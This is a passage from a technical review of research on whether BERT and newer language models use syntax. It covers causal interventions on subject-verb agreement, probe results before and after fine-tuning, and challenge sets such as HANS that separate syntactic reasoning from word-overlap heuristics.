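In BERT-base, the edits worked as predicted only in the middle layers, from about layer 5 to layer 8. Encoding the verb as inside the clause raised the probability of the wrong verb form by up to 14 percentage points, from a starting point of 8%. The opposite edit lowered it by at most 2 points, but there was little room for improvement. In sentences where BERT originally favoured the wrong form, that edit lowered its probability by up to 16 points.

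Several checks support a grammatical explanation. The edits had no significant effect when both nouns had the same number or when the sentence had no relative clause. Edits along random directions didn't produce the predicted pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly, so BERT seems to represent these clauses partly as a general category. BERT-large gave similar results in its middle layers.

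Probes could detect relative clauses at every layer of BERT-base, but the edits changed verb agreement only when made in the middle layers. Since the editing method is linear, it may have missed ways that other layers use this information. Even after the strongest edit, BERT's average error probability was only about 22%. Either the edit was incomplete or BERT has other ways to identify the subject.

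### Following number from the subject to the verb

To predict "goes" in "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", BERT must pass the grammatical number of "boy" to the position of the masked verb. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) traced this transfer by erasing number from either the subject or the masked verb at different layers.

Erasing number from the subject lowered agreement accuracy only up to layer 8, while erasing it from the verb position lowered accuracy only after layer 9. By then the information had evidently moved from the subject to the verb position. A linear probe could still read the subject's number almost perfectly at every layer, including the last four, where erasing it no longer affected the verb. A probe can therefore decode information from a word at layers where the model no longer uses it.

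Lasri and colleagues also found that BERT encodes number differently for nouns and verbs. Erasing directions learned from verbs had no effect at the subject, and erasing directions learned from nouns had little effect at the verb. This also serves as a control for unintended damage from erasure, since the same method did harm only when the directions matched the type of word.

To find how information about number reaches the verb, they blocked attention between words. Blocking it in a single layer made almost no difference. When they stopped the verb position from attending to the subject across several layers, accuracy fell by about 10 points. When they stopped every token from attending to the subject, it fell by up to 40 points. Much of the information about number therefore reaches the verb through other words. This helps explain why no single attention head has to link a verb to its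 subject, even though the two are linked grammatically.

### Interventions on newer models

Researchers have since found similar effects in text-generating models. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) studied Pythia-70M, a model somewhat smaller than BERT-base. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each vector as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. Removing "plural" features from the subject in prompts such as "the men in the park" made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject made it produce plural verbs. "Singular" features had less influence, so the model seems to mark plurals and treat the singular as the default. Plural nouns also had features that did not affect the verb. Two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, gave similar results.

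Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, asked whether models handle related constructions with the same components. They used activation patching, which needs no trained classifier. The model processes two sentences that differ in one word, such as "The man knows who the teacher liked" and "The man knows that the teacher liked". The first can end there, but the second still needs an object, such as "her". The researcher then copies the output of one component, such as an attention head, from one run into the other. If the prediction shifts towards the continuation of the sentence the output came from, that component carries relevant information.

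In Pythia 1B, the same three attention heads in the middle layers contributed to seven constructions of this kind, including questions, relative clauses and sentences like "It was the man that the boss scared". Larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models also had mechanisms shared across constructions. For negative polarity items such as "any" and "ever", the important components differed between constructions.

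Multiplying the three heads' output by up to 1.5 improved or maintained Pythia 1B's accuracy on BLiMP's filler–gap sets, which test the same kind of construction. Accuracy also rose on other phenomena, including subject–verb agreement across distracting nouns, so the heads may track sentence structure more generally. But when Timkey and Linzen redirected agreement heads in GPT-2, the model still mostly favoured the correct verb, so a model can have heads that help with syntax without depending on any particular one.

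### Interventions on classifiers

All of these experiments measure word prediction. There is much less evidence on classifiers. None of the studies below erases syntax trees or semantic roles from a fine-tuned BERT and then measures its accuracy on the task.

The study closest in setting is *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019). They fine-tuned BERT-base on seven GLUE tasks, including inference, paraphrase and sentiment, and then disabled attention in selected heads, a method known as head ablation. Disabling some heads improved performance by up to 3.2 points. The classifiers therefore didn't need everything those heads computed, but this is weak evidence about their use of linguistic information. Many heads had similar attention patterns, so others may still supply what a disabled head computed. It is also rarely clear what a head represents. In pretrained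 BERT, they found only two heads out of 144 that tended to link a verb or similar word to the phrases that fill its semantic roles, and they describe this as limited evidence.

They also tried a much blunter intervention, which was to replace all the pretrained weights with random ones before fine-tuning:

| Task | Random starting weights (%) | Pretrained starting weights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 80.5 | 92.0 |
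| Inference (MNLI) | 61.0 | 78.6 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 49.5 | 84.4 |

Pretraining evidently helps a lot, especially on QNLI, where a model without it did no better than chance. But the comparison removes word meanings, syntax and everything else at once, so it doesn't show which of them the classifier needs. It does suggest that a sentiment classifier can achieve most of a pretrained model's performance by learning from labelled reviews alone.

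In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020) estimate how a specific concept affects a classifier's predictions. In their example, a classifier judges the sentiment of political news. Articles about a controversial politician may also contain many negative adjectives, so a correlation can't show whether the name or the adjectives determine the prediction. To separate the two effects, the researchers train a second copy of BERT to "forget" one concept before it learns the task. An adversarial objective makes the concept hard to predict from the copy's vectors, while another objective preserves related concepts. They then estimate the concept's effect from the difference between the classifier's predictions with the original BERT and with the copy.

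Feder and colleagues applied this to adjectives, topics, gender and race in sentiment and mood classifiers. For three of their four datasets, they could compare their estimates with the effect of changing the text itself. Only the adjective experiment concerns a linguistic category, and it tests reliance on a class of words, not on sentence structure. The method also changes the model under study. Elazar and colleagues point out that adversarial training requires retraining the encoder and can leave some of the information in place.

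Belrose and colleagues tested erasure on a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies. The classifier was trained on frozen CLS vectors from BERT, which was not fine-tuned. After LEACE erased gender from the vectors, accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while a measure of how much the classifier's accuracy on each profession differed between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The classifier had been using gender, so a small change in overall accuracy can hide the use of a property. The same could be true of a syntactic property that affects only certain sentences.

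Kumon and Yanaka come closest to an intervention on syntax in an inference task. They used HANS, a set of inference pairs in which word overlap does not reliably predict the label. In an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B, multiplying the output of the attention heads for filler–gap constructions by 1.5 raised accuracy from 52.3% to 54.9%, and weakening them lowered it to 51.6%. Both changes fit the idea that syntax helps, but random guessing would score 50%, and they report no comparison with other heads. The model was also given a few examples in its prompt rather than fine-tuned on inference, so the result may not apply to a BERT classifier.

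Ravfogel and colleagues proposed a more direct test, editing the vectors of an inference model to swap the encoded agent and patient. Given the premise "Maria thanked the doctor" and the hypothesis "The doctor thanked Maria", a classifier that uses semantic roles should then move towards entailment, while one that only counts shared words shouldn't change its answer. A change in the predicted direction would be strong evidence of use, but no change would be harder to interpret, because the classifier might encode the roles in a form that a linear edit can't change.

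## How fine-tuning changes the linguistic information in the vectors

Few studies erase or edit linguistic information inside a fine-tuned classifier. Many more train the same probes on BERT before and after fine-tuning and compare the scores. They agree that the lower layers change little. In the top layers, they report anything from a small gain in probe scores to a loss of almost 30 points, depending on the task, the length of training and the vectors probed.

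### Small losses on inference and question answering

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020), Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base separately on MNLI, SQuAD and dependency parsing. They included parsing as a contrast, particularly because earlier work suggested that pretrained BERT already contains much of the information needed for it. They then trained edge probes, which label given words or phrases, on the original model and each fine-tuned one.

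The table gives F1 scores for the original BERT-base and the change in points from those scores for the other models. Two of these are baselines: the word vectors that enter BERT's first layer and a BERT with random weights.

| Probe | Original BERT | Word vectors | Random weights | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.5 | −9.0 | −13.6 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
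| Constituents | 84.4 | −24.1 | −12.9 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 |
| Dependencies | 95.5 | −15.6 | −18.2 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +0.2 |
| Entity type | 96.2 | −6.6 | −10.0 | −0.3 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Semantic roles | 92.9 | −13.6 | −15.0 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 |
| Coreference | 95.7 | −5.8 | −6.2 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Proto-roles | 84.6 | −6.6 | −12.2 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Relations | 79.5 | −20.7 | −40.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 |

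After fine-tuning on MNLI, scores fell by less than a point on every probing task except constituents, and scores vary by about 0.7 points between fine-tuning runs. Fine-tuning on SQuAD lowered scores more for dependencies and semantic roles, although answering questions about who did what would seem to require both. Even these losses are much smaller than the gap between BERT and either baseline. The model fine-tuned for parsing gained 4.4 points on constituents but almost nothing on dependencies, probably because an edge probe only labels a link between two given words, while a parser has to find the link.

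Structural probes, which reconstruct syntax trees from distances between word vectors, gave a similar result. Fine-tuning on parsing improved their scores from about layer 5 upwards. Fine-tuning on MNLI or SQuAD lowered them slightly, mainly in the final layer. The share of correct links and correct roots fell more than the accuracy of the ranking of all word distances, so fine-tuning on these two tasks seems to make the encoded tree less precise more than it rearranges it.

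Merchant and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning causes no catastrophic forgetting of linguistic information. However, they followed the edge-probing procedure of Tenney and colleagues, whose probes read either a mixture of all layers or the top layer joined to the word vectors. Both inputs can supply some of the information that the top layer has lost. Probes that read one layer at a time often find larger losses.

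### The top layers change most

A probe detects only the property it is trained on. To measure change of any kind, Merchant and colleagues used representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. They ran the same text through the original and the fine-tuned model and picked 5,000 tokens at random. For each model and layer, they computed the cosine similarity of every pair of these tokens, about 12.5 million values, and then correlated the two sets of values:

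RSA = corr( cos(aᵢ, aⱼ), cos(bᵢ, bⱼ) ) over all pairs i < j,

where aᵢ is token i's vector in the original model and bᵢ is its vector in the fine-tuned one. A score of 1 means that the pattern of similarities is the same, even if all the vectors have rotated together.

A low RSA score doesn't mean that linguistic information is gone. Suppose that vectors have two coordinates, one for grammatical number (1 or −1) and one for sentiment (1 or −1), and that four tokens cover the four combinations. If fine-tuning triples the sentiment coordinate, the RSA score falls to about 0.59, but a linear probe could still read grammatical number perfectly.

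On Wikipedia sentences, fine-tuning hardly changed the layers nearest the input for any task. The MNLI model's similarity to the original BERT was still 0.84 at the second-to-last layer. The SQuAD model resembled the original up to layer 7 and then diverged steeply, while the parser began to diverge at layers 4 and 5.

To find out whether these changes matter for the task, Merchant and colleagues froze the lower layers during fine-tuning. MNLI accuracy dropped little as long as the last two layers could change. SQuAD scores fell clearly once three or fewer layers could change, and parsing scores fell even faster. The researchers also removed upper layers. According to their text, three layers were enough to get close to full performance on MNLI and five on SQuAD, though a figure caption gives layer 6 for both. Most MNLI pairs therefore seem to need only shallow processing. That processing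 could be matching shared words, but it could also include some use of syntax, since BERT's lower layers already encode part of speech and many short grammatical links.

Fine-tuning on MNLI also changed BERT's vectors much more for MNLI pairs, which resemble the training data, than for Wikipedia sentences. Edge and structural probes use sentences annotated for linguistic structure, not MNLI pairs, so they may underestimate how much fine-tuning changes the vectors of the classifier's usual input.

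### Larger losses in other studies

In *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) fine-tuned BERT and two other pretrained models, RoBERTa and XLNet, on six GLUE tasks, then trained linear probes on every layer for part of speech, short phrases and semantic tags. On most tasks, BERT kept all of this information up to layer 9 and lost varying amounts in higher layers. On MNLI, the decline began between layers 5 and 7. In the other two models, it began as early as layer 5 on several tasks and was much larger, with drops of more than 35% in RoBERTa and 70% in XLNet.

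BERT stores part of speech redundantly. Durrani and colleagues ranked the components of the vectors across all layers by their importance to a part-of-speech probe, then trained a new probe on only the least important 5%. The new probe was 94.9% accurate on the original BERT and 93.9% accurate after BERT was fine-tuned on MNLI. For XLNet, accuracy fell from 91.2% to 41.1% after fine-tuning on MNLI and to 10.3% after fine-tuning on QNLI. Results on BERT may therefore understate how much fine-tuning changes other encoders.

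The result of probing a whole sentence also depends on how the researcher condenses the sentence into one vector. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues, 2020) compared the CLS vector with the average of all the token vectors. The fine-tuning tasks included judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable (CoLA) and classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2). One of the probes detects whether two neighbouring words have swapped places. The table shows the average change in this probe's accuracy over layers 7 to 12, in percentage points. ALBERT is a variant of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer.

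| Model | CoLA, CLS vector | CoLA, average vector | SST-2, CLS vector | SST-2, average vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | +4.7 | +1.5 | −4.6 | −3.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | +5.4 | +1.7 | −7.2 | −4.9 |
| ALBERT-base | +3.4 | +0.7 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

Fine-tuning on grammatical acceptability improved the CLS vector's results on word order in all three models, but much of the information was already in the token vectors, and fine-tuning gathered it into CLS. Most of the gain disappears with the average vector, and the fine-tuned CLS vector rarely did better than the original model's average vector. Attention weights in RoBERTa support this explanation. Mosbach and colleagues measured how widely the CLS token spreads its attention with the entropy −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ, where aᵢ is the weight it gives to token i. The entropy rose sharply in the last three layers after fine-tuning on CoLA, but hardly changed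 when they fine-tuned RoBERTa on the average vector instead.

The losses after SST-2 are harder to interpret. Mosbach and colleagues attached the original word-prediction layer to the fine-tuned models and found that they predicted masked words worse, especially after SST-2. Restoring the original top layers reversed most of this decline. They point out that these results can't show whether the models lost linguistic information or only stored it in a form that a linear probe, or the original word-prediction layer, could no longer use.

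Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model*, probed the CLS vector for 68 features of a sentence, such as its length, the depth of its syntax tree and its share of determiners. They fine-tuned BERT-base ten times, each time to tell from one English sentence whether the writer's native language was Italian or one other language. They scored each probe by the rank correlation between predicted and true values. At the top layer, the correlation for tree depth fell by 0.014 after fine-tuning on Korean versus Italian and by 0.056 after Spanish versus Italian. The correlation for vocabulary variety fell by 0.075 and 0.20 respectively.

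The Spanish–Italian task was also the hardest, with 70.0% accuracy compared with 85.7% for Korean–Italian. Miaschi and colleagues suggest that telling related languages apart requires more task-specific information, which displaces general information about the sentence. They also found that when the probe's error on a feature differed significantly between correctly and incorrectly classified sentences, it was usually smaller on the correctly classified ones. They took this as evidence that linguistic information helps the classifier, but the pattern was at least as strong when they probed BERT before fine-tuning. Some sentences may be easier for both the probe and the classifier, so the correlation doesn't show that the classifier uses the linguistic information.

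Pérez-Mayos, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evolution of Syntactic Information Encoded by BERT's Contextualized Representations*, explicitly disputed the claim that fine-tuning is conservative. They trained structural probes on layer 7 of BERT-base at 30 points during fine-tuning, for six tasks:

| Fine-tuning task | Effect on the syntax trees that probes recover |
|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | Marked loss throughout training |
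| Constituency parsing | Large early gain, then stable |
| Dependency parsing | Large early gain, then stable |
| Semantic role labelling | About 12 points fewer correct links at the start, then a slow decline |
| Question answering (SQuAD) | Slow, modest decline |
| Paraphrase identification (MRPC) | Small, steady decline |

The loss from part-of-speech tagging makes sense because a word and its neighbours usually determine its tag, so a tagger has little use for a full syntax tree. The drop from semantic role labelling is more surprising because semantic roles follow syntax closely. But the ranking of word distances stayed stable for all three semantic tasks, and Pérez-Mayos and colleagues describe these tasks as mostly preserving syntax.

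Much of the dispute comes from the choice of tasks. Both teams studied SQuAD and found a modest decline there. Pérez-Mayos and colleagues found their largest losses on two tasks that Merchant and colleagues did not include. They also probed only layer 7, while fine-tuning on SQuAD mostly changes the layers above it, so their experiment provides little evidence about the top of the network.

### The number of training updates

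The GLUE datasets differ greatly in size, so Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022), in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, fine-tuned BERT-base on both full datasets and random subsets, making five passes over the data each time. The table shows how fine-tuning changed the layer 12 accuracy of the probe that detects swapped neighbouring words. Before fine-tuning, its accuracy was 83.2%. QQP is the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing.

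| Fine-tuning task | Full training set | Full | 7,000 examples | 2,500 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 393,000 | −19.5 | −8.8 | −6.4 | −3.1 |
| QQP | 364,000 | −29.1 | −5.7 | −1.8 | −3.0 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | −5.8 | −4.9 | −3.4 | −3.2 |
| CoLA | 8,500 | +6.2 | +6.1 | +5.6 | +4.9 |
| MRPC | 3,600 | −3.9 | – | −3.5 | −2.3 |

Fine-tuning on the full QQP dataset reduced the probe's accuracy to 54.1%, close to guessing. Fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples from QQP, MNLI, SST-2 or MRPC lowered accuracy slightly, and by similar amounts for each dataset. At layer 2, accuracy changed by about 2 points at most, even with the full datasets.

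A large dataset has more varied examples, but training on it also takes more updates to the weights. To separate these effects, Mehrafarin and colleagues trained on the full MNLI and QQP datasets for one pass and on the subsets for the same number of updates. For QQP, that meant repeating 7,000 examples about 50 times. At layer 12, the probe's accuracy with the subsets was within 2 points of its accuracy with the full data. The number of updates therefore explains the damage better than the variety of examples does.

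This undermines one of Durrani and colleagues' conclusions. They found that BERT kept more linguistic information in its upper layers after fine-tuning on STS-B (a sentence-similarity task), RTE and MRPC than on SST-2, QNLI and MNLI, and inferred that the first three tasks rely on it more. But RTE has only about 2,500 training examples and MRPC 3,600, far fewer than SST-2 or MNLI. RTE is also an inference task, like MNLI, so the two should need much the same linguistic information. Their opposite results fit a difference in training length much better than one in what the tasks require.

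The effect depends on the task as well as the number of updates. Fine-tuning on CoLA improved the word-order probe's score at every dataset size, so the task can determine whether the score rises or falls. After one pass over datasets of similar size, the score had dropped 17 points with MNLI but only 10 with QQP. Merchant and colleagues found only small losses after fine-tuning on all of MNLI, which dataset size can't explain. Their probes labelled individual words and phrases and probably had access to information from lower layers, whereas Mehrafarin and colleagues tested a property of the whole sentence at a single layer.

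Fine-tuning a second time can reverse some of the changes from the first. When Mehrafarin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 and then on CoLA, its probe scores were similar to those after CoLA alone. But when they fine-tuned it on QQP and then on the much smaller MRPC dataset, the second round did not restore the word-order information. In the first case, the information could have survived in the lower layers, or BERT could have relearned it from CoLA.

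### How fine-tuning rearranges the vectors

Probe scores can fall because fine-tuning moves vectors, even if it deletes no information. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, tracked this movement in five sizes of BERT. Their method sorts the vectors into groups that don't overlap, each with a single label. The groups are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in a group stays inside it. In the simplest arrangement, each label has one group, and a linear classifier can separate the labels.

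In the smallest model, with 4.4 million parameters, the vectors for part-of-speech tagging formed 3,936 groups before fine-tuning on that task and 20 afterwards. BERT-base already had one group per label on four of the five tasks, but fine-tuning still pushed the groups apart, in different directions and by different amounts. Zhou and Srikumar measured the distance between two groups as the width of the widest flat gap that fits between them. They suggest that wider gaps help because more of the possible boundaries then classify new examples correctly.

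Widening the gaps for one task can narrow them for another. Zhou and Srikumar tested this on prepositions, whose function depends on context. "At" marks a time in "at noon" and a place in "at the station". They fine-tuned BERT-base on different tasks and then trained a probe to predict the function:

| Fine-tuned on | Average change in distance to the nearest other label | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
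| Nothing | – | 87.8 |
| Preposition function | +5.29 | 89.6 |
| Preposition role, a related task | +1.02 | 88.5 |
| Part of speech | −1.68 | 83.2 |

A part-of-speech tagger should treat all prepositions alike, so fine-tuning on tagging pulled their vectors together and lowered the function probe's score by 4.5 points. The function labels were still linearly separable in the data that Zhou and Srikumar analysed, so the distinction was still present but harder to learn. Fine-tuning for sentiment classification could similarly bring the vectors of singular and plural sentences closer together, simply because number is irrelevant to the sentiment labels.

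Even in the top layers, the distances between labels after fine-tuning correlated at more than 0.5 with the distances before it. Fine-tuning therefore adjusts the arrangement of the vectors rather than replacing it, which helps explain why probes for many properties still work.

### Instruction-tuned models

Text generators usually go through instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests. There is little direct evidence of how this affects linguistic information. The 25 models that Li and Subramani probed include six pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Inflection was easy to decode throughout all their English models, including the tuned ones, so instruction tuning evidently doesn't remove it. But their main results average the two kinds of model, which would hide smaller differences, and they did not test syntax trees or semantic roles.

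Iyer and Shani (2026), in *Every Part Has Its Role*, studied a different kind of further training. They continued to train Llama-3-8B to predict the next word, on text that included extra copies of sentences with a noun, verb or adjective replaced by a related word. "The tired coach ran home" might become "The tired trainer ran home". They then fine-tuned the models on seven classification tasks and compared them with models trained on repeated, unaltered sentences. Replacing verbs gave the most consistent gains. The models whose internal representations changed most did not necessarily gain the most, so the size of a change does not reliably predict its effect on a task.

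### Keeping information without using it

Merchant and colleagues noted that fine-tuned models often fail on challenge sets that require syntax, even though probes still find syntax in their vectors. They suggested that the information is available but that the models don't always use it to make predictions. Experiments by Ravichander and colleagues test this more directly. They trained some inference models only on past-tense sentence pairs, so tense could not help the models choose a label. They trained others only on pairs with singular subjects, and others only on pairs with singular objects.

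Each cell in the table gives two probe accuracies, the first for models trained on samples of ordinary MNLI and the second for models trained on equally many pairs where the property was constant. Guessing would score 50%.

| Sentence encoder | Tense (%) | Subject number (%) | Object number (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (sum of word vectors) | 82.4 / 82.2 | 76.6 / 75.7 | 75.5 / 74.4 |
| LSTM, average of states | 82.9 / 82.8 | 79.5 / 78.8 | 76.1 / 75.5 |
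| LSTM, maximum of states | 81.1 / 81.0 | 78.6 / 79.5 | 74.8 / 72.4 |
| LSTM, last state | 80.4 / 78.4 | 81.5 / 78.9 | 72.7 / 72.8 |

An LSTM is a type of recurrent network. The largest difference is 2.6 points, and most are below one. The probes could not rely on memorised words, because the verbs or nouns that carry the property differed between their training and test data. The control was imperfect because Ravichander and colleagues selected the pairs with an automatic parser whose labels matched the original probing labels only 88% to 89% of the time. The selection may include a few pairs with another tense or number, though probably too few to explain such similar scores.

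The same was true of models that started from random word vectors, although their probe scores were lower. In the bag-of-words model, probes predicted tense with about 61% accuracy whether or not tense had varied in training.

Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which two strings of letters count as entailment if they start with the same letter, "a" or "b". They inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random, so that it had no connection with the answer. A probe could still detect "c" in the vectors of a trained LSTM well above chance. It was less accurate when the vectors were smaller, perhaps because smaller vectors have less room for information the task doesn't require. BERT-base has 768 numbers per token at every layer, which leaves room for a lot of such information.

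None of these models was BERT, and Ravichander and colleagues left Transformers to future work. Their result still shows that a probe can detect information the classifier does not need.

A loss also doesn't show that the classifier doesn't use the information. Suppose an inference model computes in layer 6 that the doctor thanks someone in the premise but is thanked in the hypothesis. Later layers then need to carry only a signal that the two sentences don't match, and by layer 12 the CLS vector may contain little more than the predicted label. A probe of layer 12 would find hardly any syntax, but erasing the syntax at layer 6 would change the answer.

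## Test sentences that separate syntax from word overlap

Probes can't settle whether a fine-tuned classifier uses syntax, so researchers also test its answers. They build sentence pairs for which a syntactic analysis gives one label and a shallow rule, such as matching words, gives another. On these pairs, BERT-base fine-tuned for natural language inference usually gives the shallow rule's label. But its scores vary widely between training runs, and BERT-large does much better.

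### How a challenge set works

"The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A classifier could get this right by working out who paid whom, or by checking that every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. If the premise is instead "The actor was paid by the judge", the words are the same but the hypothesis no longer follows. A classifier that only matches words will still predict "entailment". A challenge set is a collection of cases like this, which distinguish the two strategies.

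*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), built around three shallow heuristics. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis that uses only words from the premise. Under the subsequence heuristic, those words must also form an unbroken string in the premise, and under the constituent heuristic, that string must also be a complete unit in the premise's syntax tree. For each heuristic, the table gives an example where it fails and the numbers of MNLI training examples that support and contradict it. Each row's counts include those in the rows below.

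| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow | Supporting | Contradicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

When an MNLI hypothesis uses only words from its premise, the correct label is "entailment" 89% of the time. Even the 261 exceptions may do little to stop a classifier from learning to predict entailment from word overlap. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so the classifier can keep the overlap rule and add an exception for negation.

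HANS has 30 templates with 1,000 pairs each, and the heuristics give the right label in half of them. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, so a classifier can't reject a hypothesis just because it is absurd, like "The book read the student". Contradiction and neutral both count as non-entailment, so guessing randomly between entailment and non-entailment would be right half the time.

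### BERT's scores on HANS

BERT-base scored 84% on MNLI after fine-tuning. On HANS, its accuracy depended almost entirely on whether the heuristic gave the right label:

| Heuristic | Accuracy where it is right (%) | Accuracy where it is wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95 | 16 |
| Subsequence | 99 | 4 |
| Constituent | 98 | 16 |

Human errors were much more balanced. Crowdworkers scored 75% on the entailment pairs and 77% on the others, and three linguists averaged 97% overall.

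BERT still did better than the three older models in the study, which scored 1% to 2% on examples where the overlap heuristic gives the wrong answer. BERT's accuracy on these examples also varied with sentence structure. It got 39% right when the premise was like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and the hypothesis was like "The actor saw the doctor", but none when the hypothesis only swapped the premise's subject and object.

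A lack of syntactic information is an unlikely explanation for fine-tuned BERT's errors on HANS. Pretrained BERT distinguishes subjects from objects well enough to choose the right verb form, and fine-tuning on MNLI barely lowers its edge-probing scores for dependencies. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the classifier probably had access to syntactic information, but that MNLI did not make clear how this information relates to inference. The architecture isn't the obstacle either, because BERT scored close to 100% on HANS after they added similar pairs to its training data.

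HANS alone can't show that shared words cause the errors, because every hypothesis in it reuses words from its premise. A general tendency to answer "entailment" to short, simple sentences would produce the same pattern. Errors on MNLI make overlap the more likely cause. In one MNLI pair, a man leaves his mare Whitebelly behind and borrows a horse called Gray Cloud, and the hypothesis swaps the two names. All 100 classifiers in a later study got this pair wrong.

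### One hundred training runs

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights and with the same data. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

On MNLI, all the runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average. On the HANS pairs where the lexical overlap heuristic is wrong, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. If each run had an independent 28% chance of getting each of the 5,000 pairs right, the standard deviation would be about 0.6 points, so luck on individual pairs doesn't explain the variation between runs.

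Published single runs differ just as much. Chien and Kalita (*Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, 2019) also fine-tuned BERT-base, which scored 84.2% on MNLI. The table compares their HANS results with the original results and with the 100 runs. The correct label for every case in the table is non-entailment.

| Premise and hypothesis | Original run (%) | Chien and Kalita (%) | 100 runs, mean (%) | 100 runs, range (%) |
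|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0 | 73 | 19 | 0–66 |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. / The artists saw the manager. | 25 | 75 | 41 | 4–76 |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised. / The author saw the judge. | 18 | 50 | 33 | 9–67 |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. / The athlete saw the judge. | 39 | 72 | 45 | 12–72 |
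| The student was stopped by the doctor. / The student stopped the doctor. | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0–4 |

The original run and Chien and Kalita's each show how one set of weights behaves, not how BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI behaves in general. A reader might conclude from the first that fine-tuned BERT can't use the difference between subject and object for inference, and from the second that it usually can. Even an average over five runs has a standard error of about 5 points on the lexical overlap pairs. The same caution applies when researchers disable heads or erase information in a single fine-tuned model.

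All 100 runs started from the same pretrained weights, so they began with the same linguistic information but differed in how much fine-tuning led them to rely on it. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the training data equally well, so small random differences determine which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites evidence for this from Juneja and colleagues. They found that the runs that did well on the lexical overlap pairs and those that did badly lie in separate basins, which are low-loss regions of the space of possible weights.

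The passive is an exception to this variation. Every run scored 4% or less when the hypothesis wrongly turned a passive sentence into an active one, as in "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The authors supported the tourists". The more successful runs don't seem to be simply checking word order, even though these are the only pairs in the table whose hypothesis keeps the premise's words in their original order. Such a check would also reject the correct active version, "The tourists supported the authors", and every run accepted at least 99% of pairs like that. The runs seem to have treated almost any active version of a passive sentence as entailed, regardless of who did what.

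### Shuffling the words

Another way to test for syntax is to scramble ordinary test sentences and check whether the classifier's answer changes. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, did this on six GLUE tasks with classifiers based on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They shuffled one sentence in each input and left any other text alone. They used only examples that the classifier had labelled correctly, with equal numbers of each label, so accuracy starts at 100% and chance is 50%. Their sensitivity score is

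s = (100 − p) / (100 − 50),

where p is the accuracy after shuffling single words. A score of 0 means that shuffling has no effect, and 1 means that accuracy falls to chance.

| Task | Single words shuffled (%) | Three-word groups shuffled (%) | Two nouns swapped (%) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 50.7 | 56.4 | 71.8 | 0.99 |
| Inference (RTE) | 75.7 | 85.2 | 85.9 | 0.49 |
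| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 83.2 | 89.0 | 86.9 | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 83.9 | 89.4 | 96.5 | 0.32 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 84.0 | 90.6 | 97.8 | 0.32 |
| Whether a passage answers a question (QNLI) | 89.4 | 95.3 | 94.3 | 0.21 |

CoLA is the exception because its labels depend on word order. The classifiers labeled nearly all the shuffled sentences unacceptable, which is sensible but counts as wrong for the half that were acceptable before shuffling. So fine-tuned BERT models can be highly sensitive to word order when the task depends on it.

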